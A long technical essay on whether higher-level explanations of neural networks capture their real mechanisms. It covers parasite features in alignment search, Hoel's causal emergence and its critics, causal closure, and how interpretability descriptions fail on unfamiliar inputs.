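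This reply shows that a result isn't necessarily an illusion just because it uses an ignored direction. It doesn't show that the first example is genuine, since the effect there depends on a number that never changes on real inputs. Wu and colleagues also argued that results from distributed alignment search are useful because they let people predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues think that stating the purpose of the explanation can settle the dispute. That settles whether the result is useful, but the two sides can still disagree about whether the network uses the feature when nobody intervenes.

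### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* also describes a more general version of the problem, which doesn't require a dormant direction. When an analyst swaps one coordinate of a reversible linear map, the activations become

$$h_{\text{new}}=h_{\text{base}}+\bigl[r\cdot(h_{\text{source}}-h_{\text{base}})\bigr]\,w$$

The vector $r$ picks out a difference between the two inputs, and $w$ is the direction in which the swap moves the activations. The two vectors are the same for a rotation but can differ for other linear maps, provided that $r\cdot w=1$. A map can therefore detect one property of the input and change another.

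English has no rule that a masculine subject takes "is" and a feminine subject takes "are", and a competent model doesn't follow one. Suppose the model stores the subject's gender as −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and stores grammatical number separately, choosing "is" if the number value is negative and "are" if it is positive. "The man next to the counter" might give (−1, −2), and "The woman next to the counter" might give (1, −2). The second value is negative in both because both subjects are singular.

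Now let $r=(1,0)$ and $w=(1,2)$. With the man as the base and the woman as the source, the difference in gender is 2, so the swap gives

$$(-1,-2)+2\,(1,2)=(1,2)$$

The second number is now positive, and the model outputs "are". The swap makes the subject's gender appear to control the verb, because the map has joined two directions that the model uses for different purposes. The paper calls this kind of feature a parasite feature.

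A rotation is less able to do this, because it can change the second number by at most half the difference in gender. Here that would move the number from −2 to −1 and leave the verb as "is". With a larger difference in gender, or a second number closer to zero, a rotation could change the verb too. The paper proves that linear maps can create parasite features when the two groups of inputs are far enough apart compared with the variation within each group. It proves a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

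The researchers tried the invented rule on Pythia-1B. They used a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates, so the combined map was only slightly more flexible than a rotation. On sentences they had not used to fit the map, swaps between masculine and feminine subjects strongly affected the choice between singular and plural verbs. Rotations alone had a weaker and less consistent effect.

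This example wouldn't mislead anyone, because the model still follows "the woman" with "is" on an ordinary run. Parasite features are more misleading when the proposed algorithm gives the right answers on ordinary runs. For example, an algorithm for two-digit addition might carry a one when adding 27 and 64 but not when adding 18 and 11. If a model stores whether to carry as a variable, replacing its value in 27 + 64 with its value from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81.

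Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of these sums right, but earlier work using rotations had failed to find a carry variable in it. The slightly more flexible map appeared to find one. To test whether the model uses it, the researchers removed the two dimensions the map had identified. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% when they removed two random dimensions. This suggests that the model's addition hardly depends on those dimensions, although models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

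In a further, more convincing experiment, the researchers trained new maps to make the difference between carrying and not carrying change the answer by a number other than 10. They succeeded for every number from 1 to 9, with an accuracy of at least 96.6%. No sensible method of addition uses a carried one to change an answer by 7. Since the maps could produce that effect just as easily, the success with 10 is poor evidence that the model has a carry variable. The model may still have one, perhaps stored non-linearly.

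### Restricting the map

If analysts can use only rotations or other simple maps, the general proof by Sutter and colleagues no longer applies, because a simple map can't store a table of answers. The score also depends more on what the network has learned, as the linear results for Pythia suggest. But the restriction doesn't exclude parasite features, and it prevents analysts from finding variables stored in more complicated ways.

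Geiger, Harding and Icard mention two other possible restrictions. An analyst could allow only "natural" maps, or could decide independently what a network's states represent and accept only maps that agree with that decision. Either restriction would need a justification beyond successful intervention, because even a very strange map gives an analyst complete control over the algorithm's variables.

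Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either, because simplicity could not single out one explanation in the experiments by Méloux and colleagues. They also question whether one extra neuron is reason enough to reject a completely different algorithm. They suggest also requiring a causal reason for whatever an explanation leaves out. That would help with redundant circuits, where an analyst could check whether the excluded neurons would have done the same job.

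### Requiring the description to generalise

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem's conclusion and are willing to say that a network implements any algorithm that can be matched to it by some map, but they deny that every such algorithm explains what the network does. People usually want to know what a system will do on new inputs or after further training. They rarely want an explanation of one fixed list of answers, and most tasks have no complete list of cases.

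Their example is a child who can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. If the child really compares the two relations, the same method should work for arrows pointing up and down. A child who fails with arrows may have been representing sameness only for faces. Researchers can test a variable in a network the same way, by fitting the map on some cases and testing it on others. There is some evidence that this helps with prediction. Huang and colleagues, whom Geiger, Harding and Icard cite, found that locating a model's causal variables helped predict its behavior on variants of a task, such as judging whether a price falls within a range when the currency changes.

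This requirement works well for excluding maps that memorise answers. The maps for indirect-object identification failed on new names, which is good evidence that they had not learned a general way to track who gave something to whom.

It is less effective against parasite features. In another experiment, the researchers trained a map that used a sentence's topic (food or entertainment) to control whether Llama classified the sentence as positive or negative. When they tested the map on nouns and adjectives it had not been trained on, swapping the topic still made the intended classification about 37 times more probable relative to the alternative. The map generalised because the new words differed along the same two directions, even though the topic should have no bearing on the classification.

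Held-out examples alone are therefore not enough. The test with carrying suggests also trying the same kind of map on an absurd target to see whether it succeeds there too. If it does, the original success is weak evidence.

### Accepting more than one explanation

A pragmatist can accept several explanations of the same behaviour if each helps people predict or control it. Méloux and colleagues compare this with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world using different quantities but make identical predictions, so physicists use whichever is more convenient.

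The comparison works for descriptions that agree about every input and intervention of interest. Someone who only wants to predict a network's answers need not choose between two circuits that predict them equally well. Pragmatists can therefore keep the practical value of interpretability findings, but they give up the claim to have identified the algorithm the network uses.

Explanations that agree on one set of tests can disagree on another, as the two labels for the XOR network's output did. The carry map can be used to steer the model's answers reliably. But removing the map's two dimensions wouldn't stop the model from adding, since it still gets 98.8% of the sums right without them. The map supports predictions about what happens when someone swaps values along those dimensions, and the evidence doesn't show how the model adds when nobody intervenes.

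## Whether higher levels carry causal information of their own

A description can pass every intervention test and still add nothing to a complete account of the weights and activations. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has made the strongest quantitative case that some higher-level descriptions do add something. In *When the map is better than the territory* (2016), he argues that causes and effects can be more tightly linked at a large scale than among a system's smallest parts, which he calls causal emergence. This is not strong emergence, because Hoel accepts that the parts determine everything at the larger scale.

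### Effective information

Suppose an experimenter puts a system into each of its possible states equally often and records which state follows. Effective information is the mutual information between the interventions and their effects, or how much knowing the intervention reduces uncertainty about the effect:

$$EI=H(\text{effect})-H(\text{effect}\mid\text{intervention})$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty before anyone knows the intervention, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once they know it.

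Take a system with four states. From states 1, 2 and 3 it moves to one of those three at random, and from state 4 it always stays put. If the experimenter chooses each state a quarter of the time, all four effects are equally likely, which gives 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the intervention removes all of it for state 4, but leaves $\log_2 3\approx1.58$ bits for each of the others. Therefore

$$EI=2-\tfrac{3}{4}\log_2 3\approx0.81\text{ bits}$$

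States 1 to 3 can be grouped as A, with state 4 as B. A always leads to A, and B always leads to B. If the experimenter chooses each group half the time, the effective information is 1 bit. The grouped description leaves out detail but has 0.19 bits more effective information than the ungrouped one.

Effective information falls when effects are random and when several states lead to the same effect. Grouping states can reduce both problems enough to outweigh the loss of detail.

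### The same interventions at both scales

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected in 2017 that this comparison changes the experiment along with the description. As Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, points out, equal weights on the groups mean unequal weights on the states. Choosing A half the time means choosing states 1, 2 and 3 a sixth of the time each, and state 4 the other half. With those weights, the detailed description also gives 1 bit:

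| How often the experimenter chooses each state | Four states | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Hoel compares the 0.81 for four states in the upper row with the 1 for two groups in the lower row. The difference comes entirely from choosing state 4 more often, which an experimenter can do without grouping anything. With the same interventions at both scales, the detailed description of any system scores at least as high as the grouped one, because someone who knows the exact state can work out its group.

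### Hoel's replies

Hoel's main defence comes from communication theory. A sender can transmit a message by setting the system's state and letting a receiver read the next one. A sender who uses all four states sends 2 bits per step but loses 1.19 of them to noise, while one who uses only the two groups sends 1 bit per step without errors. Hoel therefore compares higher-level descriptions to error-correcting codes.

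The comparison is apt, but it also helps the reductionist. The detailed transition probabilities determine the channel capacity, which is the most information that can be sent per step (1 bit here). A good code therefore uses capacity that the parts already have, and Hoel accepts that no grouping can exceed it.

In *a primer on causal emergence*, Hoel answers Aaronson that if the detailed scale determined how interventions are weighted, an experimenter who wanted to know how strongly a light switch controls a bulb would have to count the atoms in the switch. That is a good reason to set the switch to "up" and "down" equally often. But it only explains why experimenters use different interventions at different scales, and doesn't show that the switch carries information its atoms lack. Hoel concedes that nobody has proved that effective information is the best measure of causation, and considers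 this a stronger criticism than Aaronson's.

Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, adds that anyone who intervenes on a group also intervenes on its members. Dewhurst concludes that Hoel has found a measure of how informative a description is, rather than new causal powers, and recommends treating causally emergent descriptions as real patterns in Dennett's sense.

Another criticism, which the survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) reports, is that Hoel put too few limits on which states one may group. Suppose a machine has states P, Q and R, where R is a permanent breakdown:

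| From | To P | To Q | To R |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Q | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Grouping P with Q raises effective information from 0.79 to 0.85 bits. The grouped description gives a 5% chance of breaking down at the next step, but the true chance is zero from P and 10% from Q. The 5% figure is wrong for both, like the average risk in Sober's smoking example.

### Causal Emergence 2.0

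Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, revises the theory. Hoel now discards any grouping whose predictions over five steps disagree with those of the detailed system, which rules out grouping P with Q. The new theory also replaces effective information with sufficiency, the probability of the effect given the cause, and necessity, which is high when the effect rarely occurs without the cause. In a more general version, determinism measures how predictable effects are, and specificity how little different causes overlap in their effects. The score is then

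$$\text{determinism}+\text{specificity}-1=\frac{EI}{\log_2 n}$$

where $n$ is the number of states in the description. Instead of picking one winning scale, Hoel follows a path of successively coarser groupings and credits each step with its gain. In the four-state system, the detailed description scores 0.41 and grouping adds 0.59.

Hoel says such gains no longer depend on uniform interventions, and that is true of the four-state system. If the experimenter chooses state 4 half the time at both scales, the detailed description scores 0.5 and the grouped one still scores 1. But both carry exactly 1 bit. The detailed description scores lower only because its four states could have carried 2 bits. The new score therefore measures the fraction of its possible information that a description carries. This helps in choosing a description but is weak evidence that reduction loses causal information.

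Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal Emergence Is Widespread Across Measures of Causation*, examined more than a dozen measures from philosophy, statistics, psychology and other fields, and found causal emergence with all of them. They also showed that these measures combine the same few ingredients, mainly sufficiency and necessity, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a dozen independent results would be. The values of these ingredients also change between levels because the effect being measured changes. Setting the system to state 1 leads to state 2 a third of the time, but always leads to some state in A. Anyone with the detailed probabilities can calculate both figures.

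Hoel's most persuasive example is a thermostat that reads 20°C. Many other arrangements of the air molecules would have produced that reading, so the exact arrangement wasn't necessary for it, but the temperature was. This is a good reason to name the temperature as the cause, and Yablo's account of proportional causes leads to the same choice. But naming the temperature as the cause doesn't require it to do anything that the molecules don't. A follow-up, *Engineering Emergence* (2025), rejects the view that only the smallest scale matters, arguing that nothing described at a higher level would then truly do anything. A reductionist can avoid that conclusion by treating the higher-level cause as the same organised parts, described differently.

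### Causal closure

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, ask instead when a higher level is self-contained. When a computer runs the instruction `c = a + b`, the new value of `c` depends on `a` and `b`, and not on the details of the transistors that store them. Let $X$ be the detailed process and $Z$ a higher-level process calculated from it. $Z$ is informationally closed if

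$$I(Z_{\text{past}};Z_{\text{future}})=I(X_{\text{past}};Z_{\text{future}})$$

where $I$ is mutual information. In other words, someone who already knows the higher-level history gains nothing from the lower-level detail when predicting the higher level's future.

Rosas and colleagues define causal closure using computational mechanics, which groups a process's histories into causal states. Two histories belong to the same state if they give the same probabilities for everything that comes next. The causal states and the transitions between them form an ε-machine. For a higher-level process, they also build a υ-machine, which predicts the same higher-level future from the lower-level history. The process is causally closed if the two machines match. They prove that causal and informational closure are equivalent.

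They also define computational closure, which requires only that the higher level's ε-machine can be obtained by grouping the causal states of the detailed level's ε-machine. If a higher-level process groups the system's current states and is causally closed, it is also computationally closed, but such a process can be computationally closed without being causally closed.

When a system's next state depends only on its current one, closure holds if all the states in a group have the same total probability of moving to each group. States 1, 2 and 3 meet this condition because each is certain to stay within A. P and Q do not, because only Q can lead to R.

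Closure is easy to achieve in uninteresting ways. Putting every state into a single group makes the group's future perfectly predictable. Pure noise is also closed, because no detail helps predict it. Rosas and colleagues identify both cases as trivial because their ε-machines have only one state. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) describes a further requirement, that a higher-level state should be able to stand in for the detailed states it summarises. This excludes the single group in any varied system.

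Hoel objects that closure identifies valid compressions without measuring what a higher level contributes. *Emergence* (2025), a review, questions how closure relates to novelty, which some consider essential to emergence. But closure is the more useful idea for deciding whether the weights can safely be ignored. It resembles Woodward's conditional irrelevance and is compatible with reduction, because the detailed process determines which higher levels are closed.

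### What carries over to a forward pass

Once the weights and input are fixed, a forward pass contains no randomness for a higher-level description to average out. It still contains many-to-one mappings, since ReLU turns every negative number into zero and many prompts lead to the same answer. These mappings are enough to produce a gain in effective information. In Aaronson's example, seven of eight states lead to state 1 and the eighth leads to itself. The detailed description has 0.54 bits of effective information, and sorting the states into two groups raises this to 1 bit. Hoel reports a rise from 2.43 to 3 bits for a network of six deterministic AND gates. Aaronson's objection applies here too, since neither comparison uses the same interventions at both scales.

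Two logic gates show how little such a gain reveals about the quality of a description. Suppose someone groups each gate's four inputs by the output they produce:

| Gate | Inputs giving 0 and 1 | Four inputs, equal weights | Two groups, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| And | 3 and 1 | 0.81 bits | 1 bit |
| XOR | 2 and 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Both groupings predict the output perfectly. Only "and" shows a gain, because its groups are unequal in size.

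Closure applies better to neural networks, with layers in place of moments in time. A set of higher-level variables is closed if their values at one layer determine the higher-level values at the next, whatever else varies. In the handmade network that compares two pairs, knowing whether each pair matches is enough to predict the answer for inputs of 0 and 1. For the question about Dallas, the variable "state" would be closed with respect to the answer if the model answered "Austin" for every Texan city and every wording of the question.

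Rosas and colleagues warn that their notion of causal closure guarantees what-if claims only when researchers observe the whole detailed system. Researchers can do this with an open model, but they must still choose which inputs to count, because the mutual information depends on how often each input occurs. Sampling the next word also reintroduces randomness, so generating a long text is closer to Hoel's original examples than a single forward pass is.

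### Measurements in neural networks

In *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*, Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel (2020) measured effective information in small networks that classify irises or handwritten digits. They set the neurons in one layer to random values, sorted the activations into bins, and measured how much information reached the next layer. To keep this feasible, they shrank the digit images to 5 by 5 pixels and used only the digits 0 to 4.

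Because these networks are deterministic, the measure uses sensitivity in place of determinism. Sensitivity adds up how much each connection transmits on its own. Subtracting the information lost where connections overlap gives the effective information. For a single connection into a ReLU neuron, the most informative weight was 1. Larger weights can transmit less, because they push a neuron to its limit whatever the input.

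Effective information changed most when the networks' error was falling fastest, and stayed roughly flat once they began to overfit. Redundant layers added to the digit network changed little during training. The results suggest the measure tracks something about learning, but they come from three training runs per task and a visual comparison of curves. The study doesn't show causal emergence, because it compared layers and stages of training rather than detailed descriptions with grouped ones. Random activations may also include combinations that no real input produces.

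*The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) uses a different measure on agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards. The measure is the amount of information that a group of neurons provides about its own future but that no subset of the group provides. The researchers treated the activations as following a bell-shaped distribution and split the neurons into two halves. They report that causal emergence, measured this way, predicts an agent's final reward. A measure can predict performance without showing that a group of neurons has causal powers beyond those of its members. Hoel also objects to measures of this kind because they depend on the variety in the observed data as well as on causes.

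### Tests on systems with known explanations

In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested more than thirty metrics for scoring higher-level explanations. They built ten simulated systems with agreed explanations, such as gas particles that follow a gas law, transistors that act as logic gates, and a transformer compiled from a known sorting program. They then created invalid explanations by altering the system, the explanation or the map between the two. A good metric should give valid explanations a low error and invalid ones a high error.

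Information-theoretic scores, including those for how well a description balances compression against relevant information, did poorly and often assigned high errors to valid explanations. The metrics the paper describes do not include effective information, so the result does not directly test Hoel's theory. It is still a reason not to treat a high information score as evidence that an explanation is correct.

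Metrics based on causal abstraction did best, though not all of them were reliable. In six further experiments with subtle faults, interchange intervention accuracy detected only two. It checks the final answer and can miss errors in intermediate variables. The paper's own metric, causal abstraction error, detected all six. It averages the disagreement between system and explanation over many random interventions, including changes to parts the explanation treats as irrelevant. These changes matter because an explanation that leaves out an important neuron can look correct if that neuron is never changed. Without them, the metric missed two of the faults.

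The benchmark is good evidence about which metrics can detect known mistakes, but weaker evidence about language models, because its only neural network was compiled from a program rather than trained. The new metric is also calculated for a given map between system and explanation, so it doesn't exclude the contrived maps that Sutter and colleagues constructed.

About 30 interventions were enough to detect most of the invalid explanations, but rare errors took more. In the sorting transformer, one false explanation failed only when the first item was the smallest, which happens in one of every $\ell$ lists of length $\ell$. The number of interventions needed grew in proportion to $\ell$ and did not depend on the transformer's internal complexity. At that rate, if an explanation fails on one input in a million, it would take about three million random tests to have a 95% chance of finding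 the failure.

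## Why a description can fail on new inputs while the weights stay the same

Random tests only find failures that occur among the sampled inputs. When a network receives a new kind of input, its weights apply as before, and a trace of the arithmetic still fully accounts for the output. A high-level description can fail on the new input because it leaves details out. It predicts the same output for any two inputs that differ only in those details, so if the network's outputs differ, the description is wrong about at least one of them.

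A description's domain of validity is the set of inputs and interventions on which it is correct. A wide domain is of little use if the description has almost no content. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* reports that, in experiments with GPT-2 small on arithmetic and logic, describing the model with different algorithms for different inputs explained more inputs at every level of faithfulness than using one algorithm for all of them.

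### A failure that the weights predict

The handmade network that compares two pairs has a domain that anyone can work out exactly. If $a$ and $b$ are the gaps within its two pairs, its output is

$$y=\text{ReLU}\bigl(|a-b|-0.99\,(a+b)\bigr)$$

where zero means "same". The algorithm describes the network exactly when every input is 0 or 1.

The algorithm records only whether each gap is zero. With inputs of 0 and 1 this loses nothing, since a gap that isn't zero is always 1. With other numbers the size of the gap can vary, and the output still depends on it. If $a$ is the larger gap, the expression inside the ReLU is

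$$(a-b)-0.99\,(a+b)=0.01\,a-1.99\,b$$

which is positive exactly when $a>199\,b$. If $b$ is zero and $a$ is not, only the second pair matches, and the answer "different" is correct. If $b$ is not zero, neither pair matches and the correct answer is "same", but the network still answers "different" whenever $a$ is more than 199 times $b$. The same happens with the pairs reversed.

| Input | Gaps $a$, $b$ | $0.01a-1.99b$ | Network's answer | Correct answer |
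|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 0 | 0.01 | Different | Different |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1, 1 | −1.98 | Same | Same |
| (199, 0, 1, 0) | 199, 1 | 0 | Same | Same |
| (200, 0, 1, 0) | 200, 1 | 0.01 | Different | Same |
| (1, 0, 0.001, 0) | 1, 0.001 | 0.008 | Different | Same |

Changing the 0.99 weight would move the failure without removing it. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues write this weight as $1-\varepsilon$ in their larger version of the network. With the same notation, the threshold in the small network is $(2-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$. Setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.001 raises the threshold from 199 to 1,999, but shrinks the output for a difference between 0-and-1 pairs from 0.01 to 0.001. Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero makes the network classify every input as "same".

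The network is always right on whole numbers from 0 to 199, because no gap can be more than 199 times another unless the smaller one is zero. If we also allow 200, it fails only when one gap is 200 and the other is 1, which happens on 1,600 of about 1.6 billion possible inputs, or roughly one in a million. Random tests could easily miss this failure, but it follows directly from the algebra above.

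The description holds on a smaller domain for interventions than for ordinary runs. Suppose the base is (200, 0, 100, 0) and the source is (1, 0, 1, 0). The network correctly answers "same" to both. If we give the second pair's neurons their source values, the gaps become 200 and 1, and the network answers "different", although the algorithm still predicts "same". For the algorithm to stay accurate under swaps, all the nonzero gaps in the set of inputs must be within a factor of 199 of one another.

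A description may give no answer on some new inputs. The larger network represents each of three shapes by a pair of numbers, and the algorithm makes no prediction about a fourth shape until someone extends the map between the network and the algorithm to cover it.

The number 199 appears nowhere in the algorithm, but we can derive it from the weights. The weights therefore determine where the description works as well as what it gets right, which supports the reductionist on this point. Nobody can do the same algebra for a large language model, so researchers have to use tests to estimate which inputs a description works on.

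### How much a shift can cost

Suppose a description fails on a share $e$ of the old inputs, and no input becomes more than $r$ times likelier. Write $P(x)$ and $Q(x)$ for the old and new probabilities of input $x$, and $F$ for the set of inputs on which the description fails. Then

$$Q(F)=\sum_{x\in F}Q(x)\;\le\;\sum_{x\in F}r\,P(x)=r\,e$$

so the description fails on at most $r\,e$ of the new inputs. If it failed on 0.1% of the old ones and nothing becomes more than ten times likelier, it fails on at most 1% of the new ones. If something becomes a thousand times likelier, the limit is 100%, which is no limit.

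With whole numbers from 0 to 200, the worst case would happen if users started entering only the 1,600 inputs on which the description fails. Each of those inputs would become about a million times more likely, and the failure rate would rise from one in a million to 100%.

There is no finite $r$ for inputs that could not occur before. If they make up a share $s$ of the new inputs, we can guarantee only that the failure rate is at most $r\,e+s$, where $r$ now covers only the inputs that could occur before. If none of the new inputs could occur before, $s$ is 1 and the description could be wrong on all of them.

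The limit is also weak for long texts. If each of a text's 1,000 tokens becomes just 1% likelier given the tokens before it, the whole text becomes about 21,000 times likelier. Researchers also don't know $e$ exactly. After 3,000 random tests without a failure, they can be 95% confident that it is below about 0.1%, which is still too high to be useful when $r$ is 21,000.

People can predict where a description will fail much better if they know what the failures depend on. Adding 1,000 to all four inputs of the handmade network leaves the gaps between them unchanged, and the answer depends only on the gaps. The description therefore works on the new inputs wherever it worked on the old ones, even if nobody has ever entered those numbers and the general limit doesn't apply to them. An analyst who knows the mechanism needs to check only whether the ratio of the gaps has changed.

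### Simplified networks and unfamiliar brackets

Before interpreting a network, researchers often simplify it, for example by keeping only the directions in which its activations vary most. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such simplifications still match the network on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers ran each simplified version as its own network to count how often its predictions differed from the original's.

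In one study, researchers trained small two-layer transformers on sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent unclosed bracket. The first attention layer appeared to work out how deeply nested each position was, and the second used that depth to find the right bracket.

The second layer compares a vector for the current position with a vector for each earlier position, and gives more attention to the positions that match best. Friedman and colleagues simplified this step in three ways: keeping only the main directions of the vectors, replacing each vector with the nearest of a few typical ones, or giving all the attention to the single best match. The first two depended on a sample of 1,000 training sequences, but the third used no data.

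The simplified model, with only four directions, made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns of opening and closing brackets. On unfamiliar patterns, the original remained almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified model often gave different answers. Anyone who relied on the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

The version that gave all the attention to the best match made the opposite mistake. It agreed with the original on unfamiliar patterns but not on brackets nested more than ten deep, where the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified version was right slightly more often.

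The researchers' analysis suggests that the main directions captured coarse properties, such as whether the depth was odd or even, and missed finer ones. For example, one activation might be −1 for odd depths and 1 for even ones, and a second might be the depth divided by ten. If depths from 1 to 10 are equally common, the first activation accounts for 92% of the variance. Dropping the second does no harm when the competing brackets are at depths 3 and 4, but it makes depths 3 and 5 identical, even though they differ in the original activations. A direction that explains little of the variance on familiar inputs can therefore be essential on new ones.

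Results were more mixed for larger models that predict the next character of computer code. Friedman and colleagues trained them on Java and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. When they simplified one attention head at a time, the simplified model's predictions matched the original model's less often in the new languages than in Java. This gap was larger for closing brackets and repeated names than for spaces and keywords. For repeated names, a model with one head simplified kept its original prediction 75% of the time in Java, but as little as 61% in another language. However, there was no noticeable gap when the models were tested on more deeply nested Java.

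The bracket experiments are strong evidence that a simplified description can closely match a model on familiar inputs and still fail on new ones. They don't show how often this happens in large models, since the models tested were small and the researchers simplified one component at a time. Fitting the simplification to more varied data might help, though Friedman and colleagues note that even then a model may represent an important feature only weakly.

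### Predicting a rule from attention patterns

A description that doesn't match a network's mechanism may still predict what the network will do. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify sequences of brackets as true or false. The training data fitted two rules, one requiring equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and the other also requiring the brackets to be properly nested.

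| Sequence | Equal numbers | Properly nested | In the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | Yes | Yes | Yes, labelled true |
| `((()` | No | No | Yes, labelled false |
| `())(` | Yes | No | No |

Every network was at least 99% accurate on familiar sequences. On 1,000 sequences like the one in the last row, 66 networks gave the counting rule's answer every time, and about 10% gave the nesting rule's answer at least 90% of the time. Another 18 classified a sequence as true if it began with an opening bracket. They can't have relied on this shortcut for familiar sequences, because it gives the wrong answer for half of the ones labelled false. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut was left over from early training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar data.

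The researchers then looked for signs of the nesting rule in how the networks processed familiar sequences. A sequence breaks the rule wherever the closing brackets outnumber the opening ones, counting from the left. Some attention heads consistently distinguished these positions from the others. Of the two- and three-layer networks with such a head, 96% followed the nesting rule on more than half of the new sequences. However, only 68% of the networks that did so had such a head.

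Li and colleagues predicted the behaviour of held-out networks from their attention heads and, as a simpler predictor, from their depth and training settings. When the networks were held out at random, the simpler predictor did better, with an AUROC of 0.95 compared with 0.85 for the heads. But when the researchers held out every network with a particular combination of depth and weight decay (a training penalty on large weights), the simpler predictor scored 0.54, little better than chance, while the heads still scored 0.73.

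To test whether the heads caused the behaviour, the researchers made every head spread its attention evenly over all earlier positions. Networks with one type of head then followed the nesting rule less on new sequences, as expected if those heads helped to apply it, but networks with another type followed it more. The second type of head was therefore associated with following the rule, even though its attention pattern worked against it.

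Prediction and cause are less separate than this suggests. The researchers found the heads that suppressed the nesting rule by classifying heads according to their behaviour on the new sequences. A quarter of the heads that were the second type on familiar sequences switched to the first type's pattern on new ones. When the researchers instead classified heads on familiar sequences, as a prediction requires, removing the attention patterns of either type tended to reduce use of the rule.

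Ablation lowered accuracy on familiar sequences by only 0.6% on average but often changed the answers to new ones substantially, so a component that seems unimportant on familiar inputs may matter a great deal on new ones. Across networks, the two effects had a correlation of just 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that other components may compensate for the loss on familiar inputs but become unreliable on new ones. The correlation may also be low partly because the effects on familiar inputs were nearly all close to zero, leaving little variation to compare.

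They repeated the study with 79 language models trained to turn English statements into questions. A model that moves the main verb's auxiliary turns "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" into "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while one that moves the first auxiliary produces a question beginning with "Doesn't". In the training examples, the first auxiliary was always the main one, so both rules gave the same question. Heads that attended to the main auxiliary on those examples again predicted which rule a model would use on new sentences, with an AUROC of 0.76. Ablating these heads changed how often models used the main-auxiliary rule by less than one percentage point on average. Although the heads helped predict which rule a model would use, the experiment found no evidence that they applied or suppressed the main-auxiliary rule.

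### Signs and causes

Li and colleagues take an instrumentalist view of these results. They treat hierarchical structure as part of a scientific model of the network, and consider it good enough if it predicts behaviour on unseen inputs. They compare their method with genetics, where researchers can link red hair to a person's response to painkillers without editing any genes. They also argue that causal experiments have limits, because changing one part of a complicated system can disturb others.

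Their results support the claim that a sign can be useful without being a cause. A barometer predicts storms without producing them. It works because air pressure affects both the barometer and the weather, so it would stop working in a sealed room. Similarly, learning the nesting rule may produce both the attention pattern and the answers on new sequences. Someone who knows only that the two go together can't tell which changes to the network or its training would make one occur without the other.

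The method also needs many networks whose behaviour on new inputs researchers already know. Li and colleagues had hundreds, but the developer of a large model may have only one. The fall from 0.85 to 0.73 with unfamiliar training settings shows that the predictor also has a limited domain, though over networks rather than inputs. A causal account of one network doesn't need a population of networks. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) found that features with a known causal role were better than other features at predicting whether pretrained language models would answer correctly on shifted inputs.

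Geiger, Harding and Icard's example of the child and the arrows suggests why this might work. An algorithm carries over to a new input only if that input gives the algorithm's variables the right values, and an analyst can look for those values in the activations before knowing whether the answer is right. The check is less likely to help if the analyst's map picks out quantities that play no natural part in how the network works.

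### Circuits that survive changes to the data

A circuit can also depend on which examples researchers used to find it. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method to limit this dependence. The method starts with a set of examples of a concept, such as photographs of crocodiles, and runs an existing circuit-finding algorithm on 1,000 random subsets, dropping each example with probability $p$. A component goes into the final circuit only if it appears in more than a fraction $\tau$ of the results. The method also leaves out components on which the results disagree.

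The guarantee follows from how often an edited example is missing. If someone adds, removes or replaces $k$ examples, all of them are absent from a random subset with probability $p^k$, and the edit then makes no difference. The edit can therefore reduce a component's share of the votes by at most $1-p^k$. The component keeps its majority if

$$\tau-(1-p^k)>\tfrac12$$

For images, Anani and colleagues normally used $p=0.6$ and $\tau=0.95$. With these values, one edit can lower a 95% share to 55% at worst, but two could lower it to 31%, so the guarantee covers only one edit. With larger sets of examples, guarantees can cover up to 59 edits. Because the researchers estimate the shares from random subsets, each guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

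This guarantee is about which components the method selects. It doesn't limit how often the circuit fails on new inputs. Anani and colleagues tested that separately, by switching off everything outside a class's circuit and measuring how often the rest of the network labelled images of that class correctly. The results for ResNet-101, an image classifier, were:

| Images | Full network | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
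|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, used to find the circuits | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| ImageNet-C | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| OOD-CV | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% | 94% |

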